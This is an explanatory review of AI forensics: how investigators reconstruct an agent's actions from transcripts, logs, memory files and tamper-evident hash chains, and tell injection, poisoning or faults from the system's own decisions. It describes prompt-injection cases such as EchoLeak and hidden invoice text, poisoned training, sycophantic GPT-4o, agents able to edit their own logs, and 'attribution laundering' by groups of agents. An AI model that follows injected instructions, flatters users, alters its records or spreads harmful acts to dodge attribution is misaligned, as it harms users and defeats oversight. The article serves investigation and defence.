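# Reconstructing what an AI system did: logs, internal state, and telling tampering or corruption from the system's own decisions

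## What an investigation has to establish

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident in which someone lost money or data, or was harmed. Investigators must work out what the system did, why, and whether a person or a fault interfered with it. The term can also mean using AI in ordinary forensic work, such as sorting seized files, which is a different subject. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, claimed to give the first working definition of the field and modelled it on cyber forensics, the extraction of legal evidence from computers. They expected AI failures to become more common because industries were adopting AI faster than safety researchers could keep up.

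Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, stated the problem plainly as whether the AI system caused the incident, and why. An early preprint, *AI Forensics* (2020), had already noted that owners may alter a system after they acquire it and that a system may also change by learning on its own. Schneider and Breitinger considered systems that someone has trained or changed to do harm, whereas Baggili and Behzadan had mostly considered well-meant systems that fail. In one of Schneider and Breitinger's test cases, a drone that films football matches is supposed to follow the referee, but an attacker has trained its vision software to recognise one player's shirt number as well. The drone drops on her when she comes near the sideline, so that the crash looks like an accident. Witnesses would describe the same crash whether it was an accident or an attack, so investigators have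 to examine the vision software to learn whether the drone could recognise her.

### How an agent works

An agent is an AI model run in a loop that lets it act through software tools and receive the results. Firms now give agents access to mailboxes, program code and bank accounts. The model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, that were fixed during training. Given a text, it computes a continuation one fragment at a time. For each output, its only input is the text in its context window: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents, and the results of earlier steps.

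Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the text in the model's context window. It also carries out tool calls, which are the model's requests for actions such as running a command, reading a file or sending a message. The model retains nothing from one run to the next. An agent's "memory" is a set of stored files, and the scaffolding later copies passages from them back into the context window.

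In a hypothetical case, a firm gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox, supplier list and bank. On Friday a clerk asks the agent to pay the week's approved invoices. The scaffolding places the request after the system prompt, and the model outputs a tool call to search the mailbox. The scaffolding runs the search and appends the result. The model then runs again on the longer text and outputs another tool call, to open an invoice. After a dozen of these rounds, the model outputs a tool call that orders a transfer of 48,000 euros. The money goes to an account the clerk never named, and on Monday the supplier asks where the payment is.

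A transcript and a system log may survive from that Friday. The transcript records the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results of one run, in order. The reasoning, also called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is the text the model wrote while working towards an answer. The surrounding software produces the system log, which lists events with their times, such as a run starting, a tool starting or a connection closing.

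In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) analyzed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in a virtual machine. OpenClaw gives every tool call an identifier that appears in both the transcript and the runtime log, so an examiner can match the two records. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may mean that someone has edited the transcript.

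### Four questions about one payment

Investigators first need to establish whether the agent ordered the transfer, when, for how much and to which account, and whether the bank received the same order that appears in the transcript. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the traces that AI systems leave and sorted forensic questions by whether current methods can answer them. They judged that established techniques are enough to determine which actions an AI system performed.

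It is harder to find out what the system had been shown. An examiner needs the context window as it was at the moment of the decision, which can differ from what is on disk a week later. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not store the assembled window, so an examiner has to approximate it from memory and configuration files that may have changed since. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how fast it disappears and puts the context window near the top, behind only the working memory of the chips that run the model.

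The investigation must then establish provenance, which means where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. The account number in the payment order may have come from the clerk, the supplier list, an invoice or a memory file. If it came from a memory file, the investigator usually has to trace it further back, because the agent may have written the entry three weeks earlier, after reading an email from a stranger.

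Finally, an investigation has to establish whether the action would have happened without that input. Lawyers call this the but-for test. An input can be present without influencing the action. For example, an invoice may contain a hidden order to pay a criminal's account, but the agent may have taken the number from a mistyped supplier list. The closest thing to the but-for test for an agent is counterfactual replay, in which investigators re-run a recorded decision with one input removed or changed.

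The test has two weaknesses. First, an agent may act differently on identical input, so the test gives a frequency rather than a yes or no. When Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could, OpenClaw still responded to a request for a reminder sometimes by creating a scheduled job and sometimes by editing a text file of periodic tasks. Second, causes can be redundant. If two invoices carry the same hidden instruction, the agent still makes the payment when either one is removed, and the test wrongly indicates that neither caused it. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of agents could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable members so that no single member made the difference, a tactic they call attribution laundering.

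Staeves and colleagues list linking an agent's actions to a user's input among the problems that forensic science still lacks techniques to solve. Without that link, they explain, investigators cannot attribute an AI system's harmful action to a person. Sardianos and colleagues separate the question of who must answer for the loss from reconstructing what happened and establishing its cause, because courts and regulators apply their own standards to that question.

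### The rival explanations

The payment has six possible explanations. The first to consider is that nobody interfered and the payment was the system's own decision, meaning an action the unaltered model produces, on correctly working machines, from inputs its operator and user meant it to have. For example, the agent may have copied an outdated account number from an old email thread. Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist on keeping this possibility on the list as the null hypothesis, in which a faithfully working model does harm without any attack.

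Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in material the system reads as data, such as a web page or a bill. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot give up confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

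An intruder or insider can instead change the system prompt, memory files or configuration that the operator supplies. Ezell and colleagues cite a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok that led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

The interference may also sit in the model. Somebody can swap or edit the weights, or practise poisoning, which is the planting of harmful material in a model's training data or in an agent's stored memory. (Poisoned memory belongs with the altered memory files above.)

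Faults can also make a system act wrongly. Hardware can produce silent data corruption, a wrong result that raises no error, and scaffolding has bugs. For instance, a bug could attach the right sum to the wrong payee even though the model's output was correct.

Last, the record may be false or incomplete. In a spoofed tool call, the record shows one action when a different one took place. Sardianos and colleagues assume that much of the evidence comes from the agents under investigation and from software that may be working with them. A log can also pass every check for later changes and still be incomplete, because some events were never recorded.

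The table lists what investigators should expect to find under each explanation, on the optimistic assumption that the evidence has survived and that there was only one cause.

| Explanation | What inputs, files and records should show | What a re-run should show | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own decision | All inputs come from sources the firm meant the agent to use, and none carries foreign instructions; prompt, memory, configuration and weights match the approved versions | The unaltered model makes the same transfer in at least some runs | Poisoned training, if nobody can examine the model |
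| Prompt injection | An email, invoice or web page in the context window contains an instruction to pay | The transfer recurs with the instruction in place and stops, or becomes rare, without it | An own decision, if the context window is lost |
| Altered prompt, memory or configuration | A file differs from its approved version or its backup; there may be traces of the edit | The transfer recurs with the altered file and stops with the approved one | Prompt injection, if hostile text led the agent to write the memory |
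| Altered weights or poisoned training | Inputs look harmless, though one may contain a trigger phrase; the weights differ from the released version, or the training data contain planted examples | The suspect model repeats the transfer; a clean model given the same inputs does not | An own decision |
| Hardware or software fault | Inputs and files are in order; other work on the same machine shows errors, or the bank's order differs from the model's tool call | A hardware fault disappears on sound machines; a software bug returns until someone repairs it | Chance variation in the model's output |
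| False or incomplete record | Transcript, system log and bank record disagree, or entries are missing | The recorded inputs do not lead to the recorded action | Any of the others |

Real incidents are messier because one cause leads to another. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training, design, the system prompt), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the material the agent meets) and cognitive errors (observable flaws in how an agent handles its inputs or carries out a task). EchoLeak involved all three. An attacker could place an email in the inbox, the scaffolding failed to filter it, and the model either did not recognise the hidden text as hostile or recognised it and complied anyway. The public information isn't enough to tell which of these the model did. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the activity logs, the reasoning traces and Microsoft's change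 records.

Access matters as much as method in an investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a fictional case, similar to that of the payment agent, in which a financial adviser's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate. The company that supplied the model has the weights and training data, and it traces the steering to poisoned examples in the model's last round of training. The advisory firm has logs, prompts and the assistant's document store. It can show that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the payment checks ran as configured, which rules out some explanations but does not identify the cause. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs. It can demonstrate a pattern of harm but cannot tell a corrupted model from corrupted input, and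 the supplier has since updated the model. The investigators' results are unusually clean, but the regulator's position is realistic for anyone investigating a system that belongs to someone else.

### What makes a decision the system's own

Suppose investigators prove that an invoice contained an injected instruction, written in white text on a white background, telling the agent that the supplier had moved its bank account. The model still computed the transfer, using the same weights and the same function that had produced the earlier legitimate payments. Nobody else took over during the calculation. One could argue with some justification that everything an agent does is its own doing, even when it follows injected text.

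The definition of a system's own decision therefore refers to things outside the calculation. To call a decision the system's own is to claim that nobody changed the model, the machines worked, and the text that led to the decision was text that the operator and user meant the model to have. Each of these conditions has borderline cases.

The firm meant its agent to take sums and dates from invoices, but not to follow instructions from whoever wrote them, so authorisation applies more to how the agent uses a document than to the document itself. Ordinary invoice fraud is a borderline case. A forged invoice with a false account number contains a false fact but no instruction, and an agent that pays it has made the same mistake as a deceived clerk. The definition doesn't settle whether the forged invoice was an input the firm meant the agent to have, so investigators do better to report the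 forgery and its effect than to argue over the label.

Whether a configuration change counts as interference depends on who the organisation allows to make it. The change to Grok's system prompt was interference if the person who made it had no right to do so. Otherwise it was the operator's own instruction, however bad. Examining the model would not show which it was.

"Unaltered" also needs a reference point, and the sensible one is the version the developer meant to release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become too flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI was unsure of the cause and suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Nobody had attacked the model, so the flattery counts as its own behaviour, even though it was unwanted. If an outsider had planted training examples that caused the same flattery, it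 would count as the result of poisoning. Staeves and colleagues warn that investigators can rarely determine from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident.

A finding of injection also does not clear everyone on the inside. The white text and the model's failure to ignore it both pass the but-for test, because removing either would have prevented the transfer. If the firm had no rule against paying unlisted accounts without a human signature, the absence of that rule passes the test too.

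The term "own decision" also does not imply that the system has a mind. Ezell and colleagues likewise use the term "cognitive errors" as a tool of analysis, without assuming human-like cognition. An own decision is also different from an autonomous one. Gruber and Hilgert propose a separate scale for autonomy: an action may follow directly from a user's instruction, rest on an interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, begin with the agent itself, or be impossible to classify. A payment that the clerk explicitly ordered can still be the system's own decision in this sense.

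### Weighing one explanation against another

Forensic scientists have a standard way to express how far a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of finding the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. Bayes' rule then says how to update:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

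In an invented example, investigators put the odds that prompt injection, rather than the agent's own decision, caused a wrong payment at 1 to 4 before they open the invoice. They then find text in the file that a human reader cannot see. Such text turns up in 80 per cent of payments caused by injection and in 4 per cent of payments that an agent got wrong unaided, since scanning and design software sometimes leaves invisible text behind. Dividing 80 by 4 gives a ratio of 20, and multiplying the initial odds by 20 gives 5 to 1 in favour of injection. If these are the only two possible causes, the probability of injection rises from 20 per cent to about 83 per cent.

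The odds that injection occurred depend on the investigators' starting odds as well as the ratio of 20. Had they started at 1 to 100, the same discovery would have left them at 1 to 5, which still favours the explanation that the system made its own decision. The ratio also compares only two explanations. An insider might instead have changed the agent's configuration to divert the money, then planted invisible text in the invoice to suggest an outside attack. Hidden text is about as likely under that explanation as under a real injection, so the ratio between those two is close to 1 and the discovery barely helps to choose between them.

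An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios from several findings only if the findings are independent under each explanation. For example, if one person forged the whole transcript, the hidden text in it and the reasoning trace that mentions new bank details count as only one piece of evidence.

For AI systems, hardly any of these numbers exist. Schneider and Breitinger nearly asked for them when they proposed that investigators determine how likely a suspect AI was to make the observed decisions compared with other models. But their experiments concern image-recognition networks, and they expected that investigators would often find only circumstantial evidence. In the payment case, investigators would need to know how often this model, with these settings, pays a wrong account when its inputs are clean. They can estimate that rate by running the model repeatedly, provided they still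 have the model and the inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that outsiders usually cannot verify that the model they are testing is the version that caused the harm.

The starting odds are also hard to estimate, because they should reflect how often each kind of cause lies behind similar incidents, and public incident databases don't provide that information. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases draw on news coverage and voluntary reports, and lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to identify a cause. Probabilities are even harder to estimate for a falsified record, because the chance of finding traces of forgery depends on the particular forger's skill.

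Methods that look inside the model might one day supply better figures. According to Staeves and colleagues, nobody has yet evaluated explanation techniques for their forensic value, and the results are hard to defend in court because their uncertainty has not been quantified. In the fictional case of the financial assistant, the final report therefore grades its findings in words: high confidence for the poisoned training, medium for the route through the firm's systems, and low for the behaviour seen from outside. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that the field has no agreed vocabulary for such grades.

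## What records an AI agent leaves behind

What investigators can learn about an agent depends largely on which files its software wrote. Gruber and Hilgert set out to catalogue those files for OpenClaw, in what they believe is the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, but the model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Google or Anthropic. OpenClaw takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can send email, control a browser, manage a calendar and run commands.

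### Comparing the disk before and after each action

The two researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then set up a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk they could copy, and copied it before installing anything. They performed one action at a time and copied the disk again after each. They installed and configured the assistant, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it start subagents, temporary helper agents that take on part of a task.

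A script compared each disk copy with the one before it and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed in. They knew what they had asked for, so they could match each changed file to the action that changed it. An investigator who arrives after an incident has only the final disk and has to use the catalogue to work back from the file to the action.

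The catalogue covers one version of OpenClaw (2026.2.2-3) on one Linux system. The project was changing fast at the time, so a later version may keep its files elsewhere. Gruber and Hilgert left out the computer's working memory and network traffic, and they did not test how long the traces last.

### Five groups of traces

Nearly all of OpenClaw's data sits in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five groups: reasoning, configuration, memory, communication and actions.

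The reasoning group consists of the model's reasoning traces. The configuration group covers the settings file and plain text files that describe the agent's persona and limits. The settings file specifies the model, the messaging channels and the agent's permissions. The memory group includes daily notes, a longer-lived memory file, a profile of the user and a search index. All of these accumulate while the agent runs, and the agent often writes them itself.

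Communication traces show who wrote to the agent, when, and through which channel. A Telegram message includes the sender's display name, username and numerical ID, which identify the account but not necessarily the person using it. The last group, actions, contains tool calls and their results, scheduled jobs, and work the agent passed to subagents.

If the payment agent from the hypothetical case ran on OpenClaw, its configuration would help show whether it could order transfers without asking anyone. Its memory files might contain an account number it had saved weeks earlier. The communication traces would show what the clerk asked for and, if read carefully, what the clerk could see. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the user and keeps the reasoning and tool calls on disk, so the clerk may have read only "this week's invoices are paid".

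### One tool call and its result

The session transcript contributes to all five groups, and Gruber and Hilgert call it the richest single source in the system. It is a text file with one record per line. The first line is a header with the session's identifier, its creation time and the folder the agent was working in.

In the payment case, a later line would have the role "user" and contain the clerk's request, with the time. The next line would have the role "assistant" and can contain several blocks. One may hold reasoning. Another holds the tool call, with the tool's name, a unique identifier for the call, and the arguments, here a command to the bank's payment program with an account number and the sum of 48,000 euros. The same line records how much text the model processed, what that cost, and why the model stopped writing, in this case to wait for a tool.

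The result of a tool call is recorded on a separate line with the role "toolResult" and the same identifier as the call. It contains the text the tool returned, an error flag and a timestamp. For a command, it may also include the running time and the exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed. Investigators need to match results to calls by identifier, because someone who counted only the calls would mistake a failed transfer and a successful retry for two payments. An exit code of zero means only that the payment program finished without reporting an error, so investigators still need the bank's records to determine whether the money moved.

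*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, lists four ways tool use can cause an incident: the tool malfunctions, or the agent picks the wrong tool, supplies the wrong arguments, or makes its calls in the wrong order. Recording each call with its result helps to distinguish these. If the call contains the right account number and the result contains an error, the tool probably malfunctioned, whereas if the call contains the wrong number, the tool did what the agent asked.

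Every line also has its own identifier and its parent line's, so an investigator can follow the chain back from the transfer towards the request. Deleting a parent line would leave another line pointing to a parent that no longer exists, unless the forger also repaired the link.

### What remains a week later

OpenClaw's runtime logs disappear first. The software writes one log file per day to a temporary folder, and a fixed rule deletes files older than 24 hours. The deletion runs when the logging component starts or its settings change. Restarting OpenClaw on Monday would therefore delete Friday's log, while a machine left untouched may still have it. Investigators should copy the logs before they restart anything.

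Deleted conversations are easier to recover, because OpenClaw leaves their contents on disk. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the session index and adds "deleted" and the time to the transcript's file name. Transcripts of sessions that the user resets also survive, under a name containing "reset", according to skills.sh's *session logs* (2026), the listing of an add-on for OpenClaw. OpenClaw also keeps a register of subagent runs. Entries in the register may last only an hour, but a subagent's own transcript often stays on disk after its index entry has gone.

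The settings file has numbered backups, each with the time it was last changed. An investigator can estimate which configuration was in force during an incident by taking the most recent backup from before the incident, and can compare successive backups to see what changed.

Reconstructing the context window is harder because OpenClaw never stores the assembled context. The session index can include a report that lists the files OpenClaw inserted into the prompt and the number of characters taken from each, but not the text. Gruber and Hilgert found that this report may be missing or may describe only the latest state. The transcript can supply some of the missing text because it contains the contents of files that the agent read or wrote through its tools. However, it doesn't record changes that the owner or an intruder made to a memory file in a text editor.

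When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction, and marks the place in the transcript. Suppose the clerk had written early on that the agent must never pay a new account without a phone call. An investigator would still find that instruction in the transcript, but the model may have had only a summary that left it out.

Even the list of tools the model could use at a given moment can be lost. In the experiments, the runtime log contained snapshots of that list, usually written just after a run began, so if the log is lost, the snapshots are too.

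OpenClaw can store only the reasoning that a model's provider returns. Some models return their full reasoning as plain text. Gruber and Hilgert report that the providers of current flagship models such as Claude and Gemini instead return summaries, along with what Google's documentation describes as an encrypted representation of the model's internal state. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful. Neither the full text nor a summary necessarily matches how the model reached its decision.

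### A call in the log but not in the transcript

Gruber and Hilgert released a program, the Artifact Examiner, that compares the tool calls in the runtime log with those in the transcripts. They say discrepancies may point to deleted sessions or tampered data.

A call can also appear only in the log for innocent reasons, because of how OpenClaw files its records. Scheduled jobs and subagents can run in their own sessions, and their tool calls then go into different transcripts from the main one. Deleting a session removes it from the index and renames its transcript file, so an examiner who works from the index will miss the call even though the file still contains it. A crash between the log entry and the transcript entry could conceivably also leave the call out of the transcript.

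An examiner therefore learns little from a call missing from the main transcript alone, because missing calls are expected whenever the agent uses scheduled jobs or subagents. The absence is more significant if the examiner has searched every session file, including renamed ones, and still not found the call. Gruber and Hilgert give no false-alarm rate for the comparison, and the tests they list do not include a staged edit of a transcript.

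In a subagent's transcript, the parent agent's instructions appear under the role "user", so a reader could easily mistake them for a person's request.

The comparison also misses some kinds of tampering. After a restart a day or more later, the log may be gone. Matching identifiers reveals a missing call, but the identifiers still match if someone changes only the account number inside a call. The log and the transcript are both ordinary files, so a person who can edit one can usually edit the other. The agent can usually edit both too if it can run commands under the same user account and the owner has not confined those commands to a sandbox (a sealed-off environment).

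OpenClaw is not unusual in this respect. *Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes a full transcript of every session to the user's home directory. The post calls these files forensically valuable and "generally unprotected". It also says that users often grant broad permissions at the start of a session and may never review the individual actions, although they remain responsible for them. Hash chains, which mathematically link each log entry to the one before, can make later edits detectable.

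### The same request can leave different traces

Forensic catalogues for ordinary software depend on the same action leaving the same traces. If an email program always writes a certain file when it sends a message, the absence of that file suggests it sent none. Gruber and Hilgert found that this reasoning holds for only part of what OpenClaw writes.

The settings files, stored credentials, folder layout and patterns of file creation, which conventional code produces, stayed the same across the runs. The reasoning text, the choice and order of tools, and the memory entries the agent wrote varied because they depend on the model's output. For example, OpenClaw did not always turn a reminder request into a scheduled job.

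An empty list of scheduled jobs therefore does not show that the user never asked for a reminder. An investigator can rely on the catalogue to find where OpenClaw stores scheduled jobs and in what format, but not to predict whether a request will create one. Randomness in the model's output and small differences in its context can cause this variation, and they also matter when investigators re-run a decision.

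### Systems that leave less behind

Gruber and Hilgert tested whether the five groups fit other systems by applying them to two lists of traces published in 2024. One, by Walker and colleagues, covers AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents. The other, by Dragonas and colleagues, covers the ChatGPT mobile app. Every AI-related trace on the two lists fit into one of the groups, but for both systems the reasoning and action groups were empty or nearly empty.

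Investigators could recover AutoGen's configuration from the scripts that defined the agents, but the software did not save the agents' conversations to disk. They found fragments of the model's responses in working memory, but only for some tasks, and the recorded network traffic was encrypted. AutoGen also kept no structured record of tool calls, partly because it had phased out its runtime logging. If the payment agent had run on this software, investigators would have had the scripts, the bank's records and perhaps some fragments from memory, if somebody had captured the memory before the machine shut down.

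The ChatGPT app left a fuller record of communication, with chats, uploaded files and voice recordings, as well as account details and the user's custom instructions. It left no record of the model's reasoning because the model appears to have run entirely on OpenAI's servers. It left almost no record of actions because the app took none on the phone in the researchers' tests. This gap does not hinder an investigator, but AutoGen's agents can act, and the researchers still recovered no structured record of the agents' actions.

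The comparison is a weak test of the five groups, because they are broad enough to fit most things and Gruber and Hilgert worked from published lists without examining either system themselves. They also point out that Walker and colleagues had not considered reasoning traces as a category of evidence, which may partly explain why the AutoGen list is short.

### What an adequate record would hold

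Ezell and colleagues asked what an investigator would need to identify the cause of an incident. They separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) should keep in case an investigator asks for it. A report could contain redacted logs, the exact versions of the model and the system, and basic facts about the tools. The retained material should be complete, including the inputs and outputs of every component, because failures can occur in filters and other scaffolding as well as in the model.

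The table sets their main requests beside what Gruber and Hilgert found in OpenClaw.

| Record an investigator needs | What it helps to establish | What OpenClaw keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The complete input to the model | What the model had been shown; also needed for a re-run | Not stored as assembled; partly recoverable from the transcript and other files |
| Inputs and outputs of the scaffolding | Whether a filter missed an injection or a bug altered an order | Events in the runtime log, deleted after 24 hours |
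| Reasoning traces | How the agent interpreted the request and the material it read | Whatever the provider returns, often a summary |
| Model version and settings, such as the random seed | Whether a re-run uses the same system | Provider, model and reasoning level; the catalogue lists no seed |
| A log of changes to the model and the scaffolding | Whether a recent update introduced the problem | Backups of the settings file |
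| Tool calls, results and errors | What the agent tried to do and what came back | Paired entries in the transcript |
| The state of each tool before, during and after use | Whether something outside the agent had already changed | Only what the tool returned to the agent |

The last row matters more than it may seem. Ezell and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. In the payment case, the equivalent would be the bank's list of approved payees. If someone had altered that list on Thursday, the agent's own record from Friday could look normal.

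Ezell and colleagues also want a record of how the agent gained access to each tool, for example with the user's password, the developer's password, or an account it created for itself. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives a reason to record identities too. An agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user who has logged in correctly. The technical record then contains no anomaly, and the investigation depends on knowing who gave the instruction.

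Complete records are expensive to store and full of private material. An agent with access to a mailbox, for example, copies other people's emails into its logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered to store nothing by default for approved customers. Ezell and colleagues concede that a fuller investigation may be impossible for those customers, and they suggest limiting who qualifies.

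For everyone else, they recommend a default storage period that developers can extend when an incident needs further investigation. They recommend longer storage from the start where agents handle money or work in other settings where mistakes are likely or serious. A short default period is a particular problem with poisoned memory. If an agent saves a false account number and uses it six weeks later, a 30-day record no longer contains the conversation where it saved the number.

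### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These are AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation (Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses such as remote biometric identification (Annex III).

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article lists the contents of logs in detail only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the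 result.

Article 12 does not mention prompts, context windows, reasoning traces or tool calls. An agent's tool calls are arguably relevant to whether it presents a risk, but a provider could read the article narrowly and log much less than Ezell and colleagues recommend.

The Act also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 19 places the same duty on providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name (law firm copy in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Financial institutions that are subject to internal governance rules keep the logs as part of the documentation those rules already require.

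None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those on the Annex I list. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

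Even then, the rules will not cover many older systems. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order operators under its supervision to retain data it needs to assess their compliance, but they can retain only data that still exists when the order arrives.

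An agent that pays supplier invoices would probably fall outside both high-risk lists. If so, these three articles would not require the firm in the hypothetical case to log what the agent did. How much evidence survived would depend on the default settings of the firm's software, its contract with the model provider and any accounting or banking rules that apply.

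## Proving that a log has not been altered

Cryptographers worked on protecting logs long before AI agents existed. Their methods make a log tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes, but the methods don't prevent them. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the basic technique to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

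### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, but changing one character gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to its input.

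In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry covers both that entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || m_i)

Here m_i is the entry, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose the payment agent's log for Friday has three entries. Entry m_1 is the clerk's request, m_2 is the tool call that orders the transfer, and m_3 is the reply from the bank's payment program. The software stores the hashes h_1, h_2 and h_3 beside them. To check the log, an examiner recomputes each hash from its entry and the stored hash before it, then compares the result with the stored value. On Saturday an insider changes the account number in m_2. Which checks fail depends on how many hashes the insider also replaces.

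| What the insider changes | Check of h_1 | Check of h_2 | Check of h_3 | Comparison with a copy of h_3 kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m_2 only | Passes | Fails | Passes | Matches |
| m_2 and h_2 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Matches |
| m_2, h_2 and h_3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Does not match |

Someone who alters a log entry can also replace all the later hashes, because computing them requires no secret. A hash chain on its own therefore detects accidental damage and careless forgery, but not changes made by someone who controls the whole file. Signing the entries doesn't help either if the signing key is stored on the same machine.

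Keeping a copy of the hash elsewhere, which engineers call anchoring, solves this. If the firm sends h_3 to an outside auditor on Friday evening, then to hide a later change the insider would need to find a different log that ends in the same hash, which is infeasible. The 32-byte hash covers the entire log up to that moment, and the auditor never has to see the log's contents.

### Who holds the latest hash

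Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these layers separately in a recorder for agents. They tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed the final entry because their design stores each entry's hash only in the entry that follows. The chain alone exposed none of ten forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows them to different people. Each version was internally consistent, so the researchers could detect the forks only by comparing them with externally anchored hashes. With anchoring, the recorder caught every attack and raised no false alarms. These results follow almost entirely from the mathematics, so the test mainly checks that the software works as designed.

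The outside party could be an auditor, a time-stamping service that signs the hash together with the time, a public log or a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run within the operator's domain still requires everyone to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is worth paying for only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on someone to trust. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

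An operator can still rewrite anything it has not yet anchored. At one event per second and one anchor per 100 events, that leaves a window of 100 seconds. Using fees measured on a test network and assumed prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that anchoring 100,000 events at that rate would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Cutting the window to ten seconds would raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

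Hashes also ease the conflict between long storage and privacy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine, hashes a digest of each record's contents into the chain and stores the contents in encrypted form. After the retention period, it clears the encrypted contents but keeps the chain, which can still be verified. A firm could then prove years later that a decision took place and how it turned out, but an investigator could no longer read the text of the email behind it.

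### Replacing the key after every entry

Anchoring needs a connection to someone outside. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with machines that are online only occasionally and that an attacker may take over in the meantime. At the start, the machine shares a secret key, A_0, with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry j it computes the chain hash, which they call Y_j, and then a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with the key can produce:

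Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)

It then derives the next key by hashing the current one, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and erases A_j for good.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only key A_501. Hash functions cannot be reversed in practice, so the intruder cannot recover A_500 or any earlier key. The intruder can delete earlier entries but cannot produce valid codes for altered or replacement ones. The trusted computer still has A_0, which it can hash 500 times to obtain every key up to A_500 and check every code. Cutting off the end of a finished log can also be detected, because the machine writes a closing entry and then erases the last key, so an intruder cannot forge a new closing entry.

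The protection covers only what the machine wrote before the break-in. Afterwards, as Schneier and Kelsey concede, the attacker can make the machine log anything. If the attacker breaks in after the machine writes an entry but before it replaces the key, that entry is exposed too. Cryptography also cannot stop anyone from deleting a file, which requires write-once disks or paper to prevent. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

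Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) applied the same principle, which they called forward security, to access logs. Stealing today's key does not compromise what earlier keys protected.

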